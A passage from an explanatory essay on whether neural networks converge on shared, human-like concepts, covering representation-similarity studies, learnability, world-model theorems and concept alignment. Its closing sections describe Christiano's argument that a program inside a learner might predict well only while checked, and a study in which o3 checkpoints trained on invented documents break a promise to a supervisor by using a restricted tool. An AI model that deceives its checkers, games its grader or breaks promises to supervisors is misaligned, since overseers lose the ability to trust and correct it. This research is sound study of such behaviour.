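Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on numerical similarities. Their results could therefore differ because one measure is local and the others global, or because only the global ones use numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by introducing spanning-tree overlap, which covers the whole data set but ignores the lengths of the links.

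All 204 pairs of models shared more tree links than chance predicts. The chance-corrected overlap generally increased with model size and correlated strongly with neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968).

You et al. then gave less weight to a shared link if its length differed between the two networks. In one version, a 20% difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 16%. That version cut the average tree score to 35% of its original value and the neighbour score to 39%. With a tolerance ten times smaller, less than 6% of either score remained.

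The advantage of larger models also shrank as the rule became stricter. This is more informative than the fall in scores, which any stricter rule would cause. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

### Why the studies disagree

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) traces part of the conflict to some measures requiring stronger agreement than others. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on which distances are larger, and therefore on every list of neighbours and on the spanning tree. The reverse doesn't hold, as the five pictures show, and neither the neighbours nor the tree determines the other. The idealised learners of Huh and colleagues agree on all distances, but the main evidence for the hypothesis comes from neighbour overlap, a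 much weaker form of agreement.

Shi and colleagues also tested the other studies' explanations. A spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up all three shared links in the example with five pictures, and about 88% of the shared links in real pairs of vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but this agreement didn't clearly grow with model size. Spanning trees therefore give only weak evidence of convergence beyond nearest neighbours.

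They also repeated the experiment with larger test sets. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Because the number of neighbours is fixed, a larger set tests agreement on finer distinctions. The overlap barely changed for two copies of the same language model trained from different random starting points, so a larger set doesn't automatically lower the score. The fall therefore shows that vision and language models disagree about details, which fits Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the models share only coarse structure.

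The challenge to Gröger and colleagues is more serious and concerns how their correction selects layers. The chance level of CKA varies from layer to layer, so searching shuffled data for the best layers tends to select those with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers where the real match is best. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In another family, Pythia, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When the layer was instead fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after correction in all four families tested. The correction itself may therefore have made the trend disappear, and whether networks converge globally remains open.

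The evidence for global convergence is also fragile. The LLaMA comparison includes only three model sizes. In a third family, leaving out one step in preparing the features changed the trend in neighbour overlap at the middle layer from 0.84 to −0.92. The re-tests mostly use language models from 2022 and 2023, which are much weaker than current ones.

Networks are also unlikely to differ only in how they scale the same similarities. If distances in vision and language models had the same order, stretching some and compressing others would make them match. Shi and colleagues found that, beyond a simple linear adjustment, such a correction explained at most about 0.1% of the mismatch, so the models evidently differ in which things they represent as more alike.

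Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't settle what their representations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose the same internal state occurs whenever a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog, or horse in poor light" and always be right. Two networks could share this state, and we couldn't tell from their similarity score which of these it represents. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the network uses the state. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also accepts that representations align but calls the further step to a Platonic reality unmotivated.

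### Comparing networks with people

Networks could form similar representations that still differ from people's. One test is to show people three pictures, ask which is the odd one out, and see whether the distances between a network's representations of the pictures predict the answer. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Müller and Lampinen, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) found that vision models don't capture all the levels at which people group things. People can group two breeds of dog together, group dogs with other animals, and separate animals from vehicles. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI “thinks” like us*, vision models generally miss such hierarchies and have difficulty with things that are related in meaning but look different, such as a violin and a drum.

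Muttenthaler and colleagues reduced this gap in three steps:

1. They took a trained vision model as a teacher and applied a linear transformation to its representations so that they better matched people's judgments of similarity.
2. They used this adjusted teacher to judge a much larger number of picture triplets.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's judgments.

The resulting models matched people more closely at several levels of abstraction and did better on unfamiliar kinds of data. Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* reports that the hierarchy appeared even though nobody had explicitly trained the models on it.

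This is encouraging for anyone who wants networks to use human concepts. A linear transformation was enough to produce a useful teacher, so the original model must already have contained much of the necessary information, but with the wrong emphasis. However, it is also evidence against the idea that ordinary training alone leads to human representations, because these models needed data about human judgments to get closer to them.

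### Separating the causes of agreement

Networks might agree because the world has a structure that any good learner finds. They might also agree because people wrote or selected their training data, or because researchers build and train them in similar ways. The comparisons between vision and language models can't separate these causes, since nearly all the models are transformers and learned from material that people put on the internet. An experiment that can separate them has to change one possible cause and leave the others alone:

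| Possible cause | Keep the same | Change | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Network design and training method | The laws of a simulated world | Networks agree within a world but not between worlds |
| Human data | Network design and the scenes shown | The captions, or who selects the pictures | Agreement falls when human choices play no part |
| Architecture | Data and training method | The type of network | Agreement is higher within a type than between types |
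| Training method | Data and architecture | The objective, or the preference for small weights | Agreement depends on the method |

Colour provides some evidence that the structure of the world shapes representations. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appeared close together in small photographs, then placed colours that often appeared together near each other. The resulting arrangement resembled both how language models arrange 20 colour words and how people perceive colours. Shared architecture can't explain this, because the arrangement from photographs was made from counts, without a neural network. But people chose what to photograph, and cameras are designed to record colours for human eyes.

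A stronger test would use data that no person selected, such as the sensor readings of a robot exploring on its own, or a simulated world whose laws the experimenter can change. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) moves toward this by studying networks that predict the effects of actions. It says that whether such networks converge is largely unexplored.

Human language contributes to some of the agreement. CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned pictures, agrees more with language models than other vision models do, and it loses some of this agreement after further training to sort pictures into categories. Captions can't be the only cause, because DINOv2 learned from pictures alone and still agrees with language models more than chance predicts. People chose its pictures, though, so this doesn't rule out human influence. One could test that influence by removing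 a distinction from a language model's training text, for instance by using one word for both cars and lorries, and checking whether the model still separates them.

Huh and colleagues also cite the similarity between networks and brains. Shared architecture can't easily explain this similarity, because brains are built so differently from networks. But researchers often train vision networks on tasks that human vision evolved to do, such as recognising objects, so the similarity may come from the tasks.

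The training method can affect whether networks form the same representations, even when everything else is the same. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders on examples from the same source. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, however many examples they were trained on. With weight decay, which favours small weights, agreement was reliable from 4,096 examples onwards. In this case, many solutions fit the data equally well, and both networks need an inductive bias to reach the same one.

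The training objective may have a similar effect. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, learners with two different contrastive objectives (which reward a network for telling related inputs from unrelated ones) end up with all distances in the same order. But when they trained real image networks with these objectives on 500,000 pictures, all 64 pairs failed the test even for neighbours.

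Huh and colleagues mention researchers' choices as another possible cause. Researchers often want AI systems to perform as people do, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Both preferences would make successful networks more alike even if quite different networks could predict the world equally well. Comparing more of today's leading models can't rule this out, because those are the models that researchers chose to keep.

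## Whether learnability predicts the concepts a capable agent adopts

Comparing existing networks can't easily show whether they agree because of the world's structure or because of the people who build them. A theory that predicts which concepts an agent will adopt would help. It might be based on learnability, since an agent can learn only what its data and computing time allow. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth disagreed about whether a theory of learnability would address the right question.

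### The exchange over the pragmascope

In *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022), Wentworth proposed a "pragmascope", a program that would take a trained network, and perhaps its environment, and list the summaries of the world that the network uses. Researchers could then compare the lists from different networks trained on the same data. He likens it to a thermometer, which is useful because a single number predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch, whatever they are made of. A pragmascope would need a similar regularity, with many kinds of mind converging on the same summaries.

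Wentworth considered the core theory about 80% settled. Kosoy replied in the comments that it lacked a major piece, a proof that abstraction is crucial to learning. The proof should show that a learner can learn hypothesis classes built from graphical models or abstraction hierarchies with a reasonable number of examples and, ideally, in a reasonable amount of time. It should also show that such learning becomes impossible if we discard any piece identified as important in the theory.

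Wentworth called efficient learnability "entirely the wrong question". A concept can be efficiently learnable without many kinds of mind converging on it, and minds might still converge on some abstractions even if no algorithm could learn every abstraction hierarchy efficiently. He wanted to know whether a wide variety of minds find abstraction, as he defines it, useful for their goals. He acknowledged that nobody had settled this, but expected the pragmascope to provide an empirical answer and proofs to follow quickly.

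Kosoy expects all the relevant minds to resemble learning algorithms for one fairly specific type of prior, the frugal universal prior. If Wentworth's formalism led to priors closer to that one, this would be evidence that he was on the right track. Kosoy also asked whether there is a rigorous way to state the question of whether abstraction is convergent, and how we could answer it for different agents. For example, one agent might consider every Markov decision process of a certain size, while another uses a prior like Solomonoff's over all computable environments. Wentworth didn't reply to this in the thread.

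Another commenter suggested that abstraction is necessary because no mind is big enough to simulate the universe in full detail. Wentworth replied that this may make some kind of abstraction necessary, but not his kind in particular.

Wentworth is right that learnability doesn't imply convergence. But the second half of Kosoy's request is to show that learning becomes infeasible without a hierarchy. If that were true, every efficient learner in such a world would need the hierarchy or something equivalent, which would be a form of convergence. Experiments with the Random Hierarchy Model provide some evidence for this, since shallow networks needed vastly more data than deep ones. The experiments compared only a few designs, though, and a proof would have to rule out every alternative.

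Wentworth also reported two small experiments. The first compared networks that classify handwritten digits, and a few misclassified or barely correct examples dominated the results. The second used networks that generate images. When two networks produced nearly the same image, small internal adjustments could change it in roughly the same directions in both. Wentworth described this as rough testing, not a careful test of the theory's predictions.

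### Concepts an agent can't learn

Learnability can help predict an agent's concepts by ruling some out, because an agent can't learn a concept that requires more data or computing time than it has. But this rules out less than it seems to, since hardness results apply to whole classes of concepts rather than to individual ones. No efficient algorithm can learn an unknown pseudorandom function from examples, but a learner that already has the secret key needs no examples. A concept that one agent can't feasibly learn may therefore be easy for another that got the right prior knowledge from evolution, its designers or a teacher.

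What an agent can learn also depends on its computing power. Suppose a learner finds the relevant bits of a noisy parity by testing every possible set:

- With 10 relevant bits out of 100, a computer that tests a billion sets per second finishes in under five hours.
- With 20 relevant bits, there are about 5.4 × 10^20 sets, and the same computer needs about 17,000 years.
- A million such computers need only about six days.

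The kind of data matters too. A learner that can choose its own inputs doesn't need this search at all.

Which concepts the exclusion argument rules out therefore depends on an agent's data, computing power and prior knowledge, and it rules out fewer as agents become more capable. Some concepts, such as those defined by pseudorandom functions, will probably remain too hard to learn. Trying all 2^128 keys of such a function would take over ten trillion years even at a billion billion keys per second. But people don't use concepts like these, so ruling them out is only weak evidence about whether an agent will share human concepts.

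### Concepts an agent can learn but might not

Far more concepts are learnable than any agent uses, so the opposite argument, that agents will adopt the concepts they can learn, can't be true in general. For instance, a learner can acquire any of the 3.5 billion conjunctions of 20 features, but only from examples labelled for that conjunction. We can't infer from the PAC guarantee which of them an agent will have a reason to learn.

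The argument needs another premise. One option is that only one set of learnable concepts fits the agent's observations. The theorems on identifiability and natural latents establish versions of this premise under strict conditions. The premise fails in a place where the same animals have feathers and beaks, because "has feathers" and "has a beak" fit the observations equally well there.

The other option is that an agent without the concept does worse at something it has to do. This gives the agent a reason to acquire the relevant information, but perhaps not in the form of that concept. For example, a sailor needs to know when a storm is coming, but might learn to watch either the clouds or a barometer.

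Even a useful and learnable concept can go unnoticed for a long time. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that many human chess concepts could be read from its internal activity. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked:

1. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered.
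2. They searched for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two, and treated it as a candidate concept.
3. They kept a candidate if an earlier version of the network could learn it from examples, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.
4. They picked chess positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. The study had few players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the results suggest that the grandmasters could learn some useful concepts they hadn't adopted on their own. One likely reason they hadn't is that they had much less experience than AlphaZero.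 The original AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, while a person who played ten games a day for 60 years would play about 220,000.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI systems will differ from people most in theoretical and specialised concepts, like those of physics or games, and less in concepts of everyday objects. The reason given is that there may be no better way to recognise what people call a dog than by the features people use. The prediction is plausible and fits the chess results. But the argument about dogs applies only to an agent that has already learned to pick out the things people call dogs, so it doesn't explain why an agent would form that category.

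### What capable agents must know

Some theorems establish a performance cost for lacking knowledge of the world. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent can adapt to a wide range of changes in its environment only if it has learned a causal model of it, a graph with probabilities that shows what affects what. They recover this model from the agent's decisions. Suppose, for example, that an agent decides each day whether to take an umbrella, and scores a point for taking it when it rains or leaving it at home when it doesn't. It normally rains on 30% of days. An experimenter now makes it rain with probability q, otherwise leaves the weather alone, and tells the agent the value of q:

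1. The probability of rain becomes q + 0.3(1 − q).
2. The best policy is to take the umbrella when this exceeds one half, which happens once q exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.
3. An observer who sees the agent switch at q = 2/7 can work backwards and calculate that it normally rains on 30% of days.
4. The experimenter repeats the test with the sky forced to be cloudy or clear. If the switching point moves, clouds affect rain.

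For almost all decision problems that meet the assumptions, the best decisions under enough such changes determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the score. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

The assumptions are demanding, because the agent must adapt to changes in every variable of the environment and its decision must not affect the variables that influence its score. The second assumption holds for forecasting but not for most of what a robot does. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that affect the environment.

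*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Its proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible outcomes. For example, a robot might have to bet, before pushing a sticky door 100 times, on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times. A competent robot bets on "more than k" when k is small and on "at most k" when k is large. If it switches at around k = 70, the door opens on about 70% of pushes. An observer can estimate every transition probability in the environment this way.

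Let P be the true probability of a transition, n the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of P is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for an event with probability one half. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is 0.015, so the agent could treat such an event as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, and that it can get from any state to any other. An agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action doesn't need such a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed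 completely at some goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires good performance only on average. Suppose one of two options succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%. An agent that can't tell them apart and picks at random succeeds 50% of the time, a third less often than the best agent. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, it succeeds only about 2% less often. An agent that does well on average must therefore make the distinctions that matter a lot for its tasks, but can ignore those that matter little. Nayebi also covers agents that observe only part of the environment, as does *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026).

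One of Nayebi's results is that if two agents approach the best possible performance and make no unnecessary distinctions, they must divide situations in the same way, up to relabelling, wherever the division matters for their tasks. This is close to what Wentworth was looking for, but avoiding unnecessary distinctions is an inductive bias that real agents may lack. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

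### From a world model to concepts

Agents with the same accurate world model can still divide it into different concepts. Suppose a room has a door, open or closed, and a lamp, on or off. One agent describes the room by the state of the door and the state of the lamp. Another uses the state of the door and whether the door is open or the lamp is on, but not both. Both agents distinguish the same four states of the room and can predict and plan equally well. The theorem of Richens and colleagues takes those states as given, so it gives no reason to expect one description over the other.

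A preference for short descriptions might favour the first agent's variables, because opening the door changes one of them but both of the second agent's. But that preference has to come from the agent's bias. In a room with many objects, an agent would need a description more compact than a table of states, but the theorem doesn't determine which one.

Richens and Everitt's theorem recovers links between separate variables, but it starts from a given list of variables and uses them to define the changes an agent must adapt to. If lamps often break while doors keep working, an agent that has to adapt has a reason to track lamps separately from doors. The kinds of change common in an environment may therefore help determine its natural concepts. To turn this into a prediction, we would have to identify those changes without first assuming the concepts.

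### What a rigorous claim of convergence must specify

To answer Kosoy's question about how to state convergence rigorously, a theorem must specify at least four things:

- **The learners.** These might be all efficient algorithms, all agents that perform well enough, or all Bayesian learners with certain priors.
- **The environment.** This includes what each learner observes and which tasks it faces.
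- **The correspondence.** Learners might share predictions, whole representations or individual latent variables.
- **The rate.** This is how much data, computation or skill the learners need before they agree to a given accuracy.

A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives conditions under which two observers' predictions converge. Suppose Alice and Bob observe the same endless sequence, and Bob gives a positive probability to every event that Alice considers possible. Then Alice should be certain that their predictions about the entire future will become arbitrarily close. For example, suppose they watch coin flips, and Alice considers all biases equally likely while Bob favours those near one half but excludes none. Their predictions will converge. But if Alice is certain that the coin lands heads 50% of the time and Bob is certain of 60%, they will never agree, because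 each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects.

The theorem gives no general rate of convergence. If Bob's prior includes Alice's model as a hypothesis, the total divergence Alice expects between their predictions is bounded, much as it is for Solomonoff's learner. Even then, they may describe the world with different latent variables. The theorem also assumes that both see the same data. Mailath and Samuelson make the same assumption in *Learning under Diverse World Views* to isolate how far additional information constrains the beliefs of people with different priors.

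Under Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, two Bayesian agents with a common prior can't have common knowledge that they give an event different probabilities (Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues, 2023, *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*). Common knowledge means that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. The theorem doesn't require the agents to share data, but it is of little help here because a common prior means that they already have the same inductive bias.

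The other results differ in what they specify:

| Result | Learners | Environment | What corresponds | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell and Dubins | Bayesians whose priors rule out the same events | Any, if both see the same data | Predictions | None in general |
| Roeder and colleagues | Networks of a certain form with identical predictions | Any with enough varied answers | Whole representations, up to a linear map | None |
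| Wentworth and Lorell | Agents with identical predictions | Data with a natural latent | Individual latent variables | None |
| Eisenstat | Learners with perfect condensations | Data that allow one | Groups of latent variables | None |
| Richens and Everitt | Agents that adapt to all local changes | Unaffected by the agent's decision | Causal graph over given variables | Error proportional to the loss in performance, if small |
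| Richens and colleagues | Agents that achieve goals with up to n steps | Finite and fully observed | Transition probabilities | Error of at most about 1/√n |
| Nayebi | Agents with no unnecessary distinctions | Any that the tasks test well enough | Divisions of situations | Only as performance approaches the best possible |

The rates in the world-model theorems relate accuracy to performance, not to the number of examples or the computing time an agent needs. None of these results shows that different efficient learners will form individual concepts that match after a feasible amount of learning.

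Kosoy has sketched a theorem that would specify all four things. It concerns agents that have access to similar information and form beliefs about the whole universe, not just their own observations. In Kosoy's theory, a belief can be a set of possibilities, and learning makes the set smaller. We say that one belief covers another if, after we add finitely many observations to each, the first is at least as specific as the second.

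For example, Alice believes that every even-numbered symbol in an endless sequence is 0. Bob believes this only of every fourth symbol, but he has also seen that the seventh symbol is 1. Alice's belief covers Bob's, because she would know everything he knows if she also learned the seventh symbol. Bob's doesn't cover hers, because no finite number of observations would tell him all the other even-numbered symbols. The ordering therefore depends only on the regularities the agents have found, not on isolated facts.

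As an agent gains time or computing power, it moves through a series of increasingly specific beliefs. Kosoy conjectures that for two such agents, Alice and Bob, every belief in Alice's series has some belief in Bob's that covers it, and vice versa. This may hold only approximately, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the second agent learns more. A formula for that error would give the rate at which it shrinks.

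Kosoy points out that even this would show only that the agents come to believe in the same world, not that they divide it into the same concepts. A stronger theorem would also compare the structure of their descriptions, perhaps by looking for mappings between string machines that preserve how the parts fit together. Kosoy thinks agents probably need such structured descriptions to learn efficiently, and considers Wentworth's graphical models a candidate language for them, though probably not the final one. A retrospective on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the theory behind the conjecture, mentions a broader conjecture about an "attractor submanifold" in the space of minds, a type of mind that others would tend to become. It also reports little progress on the theory's open problems in the year after publication.

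## What human-like concepts would do for alignment

No known theorem guarantees that a capable agent will use the same concepts as people. If an AI system did share people's concepts, people could teach it a goal with fewer examples, and the goal would be more likely to survive changes in the system's model of the world. People could also check more easily what the system represents. But the system might still pursue a goal other than the one people taught it.

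### Teaching a goal by examples

Suppose people teach an AI system to avoid harm by labelling situations as harmful or harmless. By the weighted Occam bound, (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε labels are enough, where p is the prior probability the system gives to the intended concept. At ε = δ = 0.05, the number depends heavily on the prior:

- If p is 2^−10, ln(1/p) is about 6.9. Adding 3.0 for ln(1/δ) and dividing by 0.05 gives about 200 labels.
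- If p is 2^−1000, ln(1/p) is about 693, which gives about 14,000 labels.

A large company can afford 14,000 labels, so the saving matters most when labels are scarce, for instance when a system has to learn what one person wants. A shared prior may be more valuable in situations that the labels don't cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of house cats and dogs. People know from other experience that wild cats are cats, but the training data don't determine whether the classifier should count them as cats.

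Labels can also be wrong. Suppose the labeller overlooks well-hidden harm in one situation out of 10,000. The concept "what the labeller would call harmful" fits every label, including the mistaken ones that "harmful" doesn't fit. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 2% among 200 labels, but about 75% among 14,000. A system that needs few labels can therefore learn the intended concept before it sees a label that favours the wrong one, as long as its prior favours the intended concept.

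*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory that covers neural networks, to describe how learning can favor a simple, unintended solution even when the labels are right. After n examples, a solution's score is roughly its average loss times n, plus a measure of its complexity times ln n, and the solution with the lowest score is the most probable. Suppose the intended solution's average loss is lower by 0.001, but its complexity is higher by 10. The simpler solution then remains more probable until n reaches about 117,000. If both solutions fit equally well, more data only favors the simpler one further. This result concerns Bayesian inference, and ordinary training doesn't always find the most probable solution.

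### Whether honesty and harm are natural concepts

Researchers disagree about how much probability a capable system would give to the concepts people care about. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has guessed that even systems ten times as intelligent as people will probably use concepts that people can understand, though much more intelligent ones may find better concepts that are alien to us. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values have many parts that don't follow from one another. A system that had learned all of them except the value of novelty might fill the future with endless repetitions of one good experience.

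Both could be right, because a description of everything people value may be very long even if a description of "honesty" is short. But the same word can stand for different concepts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues point out in *Concept Alignment* (2024) that people who share a language and similar experiences still differ over "love" and "democracy". They also cite a classifier that learned to label pictures "wolf" when there was snow in the background.

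Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like representations help a system learn such concepts. They wrote 50 descriptions of actions, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. Two hundred people judged how similar the actions were, and another 200 rated them from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, including morality, honesty and compassion. The experiment then went as follows:

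1. A language model supplied a similarity score for every pair of actions. These scores were the learner's only representation of the actions, and they stayed fixed.
2. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25, and received the average human rating with some noise added.
3. The learner then chose among the other 25 actions without any further feedback.

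The researchers repeated this with 20 language models. The more closely a model's similarity scores matched people's, the better the learner did on the new actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality and 0.41 for honesty. A closer match had no significant benefit for difficulty, perhaps because people find different things difficult. Gradually moving a model's scores towards people's also improved the results, which suggests that the similarity itself helps and isn't just a sign of a better model.

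Wynn and colleagues also gave one learner the human similarity judgments directly, and compared it with a learner that treated actions as similar if their descriptions were about equally long. The table shows how many choices out of 1,000 had a rating below 50 when the learners faced new actions:

| Scale | Human similarity | Similarity in length |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 3 | 430 |
| Morality | 18 | 438 |
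| Honesty | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 410 | 562 |

Learners with human-like similarity could learn a useful version of fairness from ratings of 25 actions, but not a useful version of compassion. Part of the difference may come from how many good options the learners had. The morality task was too easy for nine chatbots that read the earlier ratings as text, and most averaged less than one immoral choice. Among them, the correlation between human-like similarity and reward was only 0.1. This supports Shah's view for familiar situations, but all the actions were everyday ones, and all the raters were English speakers in the United States.

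A system can also learn well from few examples without human-like representations. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The models most and least like people both learned new categories from few examples better than the models in between. The pattern was similar when models had to recognise objects in paintings, toys and other renditions. By one measure of similarity, the five models most like people were right 62% of the time, the five nearest the average 39%, and the five least like people 51%.

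Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this pattern from information theory. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog than a car?", and the student's representation disagrees with the teacher's on 10% of them. Each answer then gives the student only 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so the student needs nearly twice as many answers. At 50% disagreement, the answers give no information. At 90%, each gives 0.53 bits again, because the student can reverse it. Real vision models seem unlikely to disagree with people this systematically, so the least human-like models may do well for some other reason. In any case, quick learning is weak evidence that a system has human concepts.

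### Inferring what people want from what they do

A system can also learn goals by watching people, but then it needs to know which concepts they use. *Concept Alignment* argues that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. One of its examples is a young child who thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, although the amounts are equal. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about how to do it.

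*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) tested this argument in an experiment. In its example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only by going through a building. The building is unlocked, but she doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude she prefers fast food.

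One study compared two programs that use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences from their paths through a grid. The first assumes that the person knows about every shortcut, while the second considers that they may not. In the hardest case, the person went to their preferred goal in only one of three grids, because reaching it in the other two required a shortcut they didn't know about. The first program confidently inferred that the person preferred the other goal, since they had visited it more often, while the second inferred the correct preference.

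One hundred people who saw the same paths mostly agreed with the second program. In the hardest case 70% of them identified the right preference, and in the other three cases at least 98% did. The second program's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, compared with 0.76 for the first program's, but both correlations are based on only four cases. The researchers had also told the second program which feature of the grid a person might miss. In real life, a system would have to work out which concepts a person might lack.

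Small errors about what a person believes can have large effects when plans are long. The same paper bounds how much reward the observer may lose by ignoring the person's simplified model. Suppose rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts 90% as much as the one before, so the total is at most 10. If the person's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by 0.1 in total, the bound allows a loss of up to 9.

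### Keeping a goal when the model of the world changes

Even a correctly specified goal can lose its meaning when an AI system learns more. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in an agent's model. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer evaluate the goal as originally defined.

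De Blanc proposes to translate the goal by finding a map between the old and new models. In the simplest example, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the one at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The translation works as follows:

1. A program looks for a map from the new cells to the old ones, and another map in the opposite direction.
2. It adjusts both maps until each model, translated through them, predicts the effects of moving left or right and what the agent sees about as well as the other.
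3. In the best solution it found, the two ends match the two ends, the second cell matches the old second cell, and the fourth matches the old third. The new middle cell matches each of the old middle cells with a probability of about one half.
4. Each new cell gets the average value of the old cells it matches. The right end therefore keeps its value of 1, and all the others have a value of 0.

If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the new fourth cell would have a value of 1 and the middle cell about one half. This compromise is reasonable, but the original goal didn't require it. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same.

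Defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, could avoid the problem, because the agent's senses don't change when its model does. De Blanc objects that the signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and that the agent may try to manipulate it.

Natural latents offer another approach. If the goal refers to a natural latent and the agent's old and new models make the same predictions, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that the agent can work out the latent's value from any mediating variable in the new model. But agents usually change models because the new one makes better predictions, and even a small difference in predictions can break the guarantee. The approach therefore seems most promising for concepts like temperature, which physicists have kept through several changes of theory.

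### When the learner's prior is worse than ours

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI systems on human feedback, argued in 2020 that a bad prior can itself be dangerous, besides making a system need more data. A prior that covers all programs also covers programs that reason their way to a better prior and use it to make predictions.

Suppose the true model of the world takes 1,000 bits to describe directly. A program that reasons about which worlds are plausible takes 300 bits to describe, and with its better prior it needs only another 500 bits to pick out the same model. The indirect description takes 800 bits, so the original prior makes it 2^200 times as probable as the direct one. The learner will then predict by running the reasoning program.

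Christiano expects the simplest programs of this kind to have goals, and many different goals would give a program a reason to predict well as long as someone checks its predictions. Once nobody can check them, the program might do something else. Even a program whose goal is to predict well may do so only for questions that people can check, and many things people care about are hard to check.

He considers this a serious problem in theory but is unsure how much it matters in practice. The argument is strongest for Solomonoff's prior, which includes every program, however slow. A neural network has limited computing time, and training might never find such a program.

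His preferred solution is to give the learner a prior so good that no program it contains can improve on it. In one version, people judge how plausible a written description of the world is and say what they would predict if it were true. Networks learn to imitate both, and the system then searches for the description that best explains a large body of data. People could read the result, but keeping the description short enough for one person to read limits how much the system can learn, so the method would also need a way for AI systems to help people judge longer ones. Kosoy's frugal universal prior could serve a similar purpose if it came close to the best prior that efficient learners can use.

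### Having a concept without pursuing it

A system may know exactly what people want and still do something else. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that its grader scores highly. If the grader is always right during training, a model that does what people want behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards, so no number of training examples can distinguish them.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

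1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, which stated that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that stated the opposite.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that required a restricted tool, and had each copy promise a supervisor not to use it.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. If the first copy does so more often, the model is siding with the grader.

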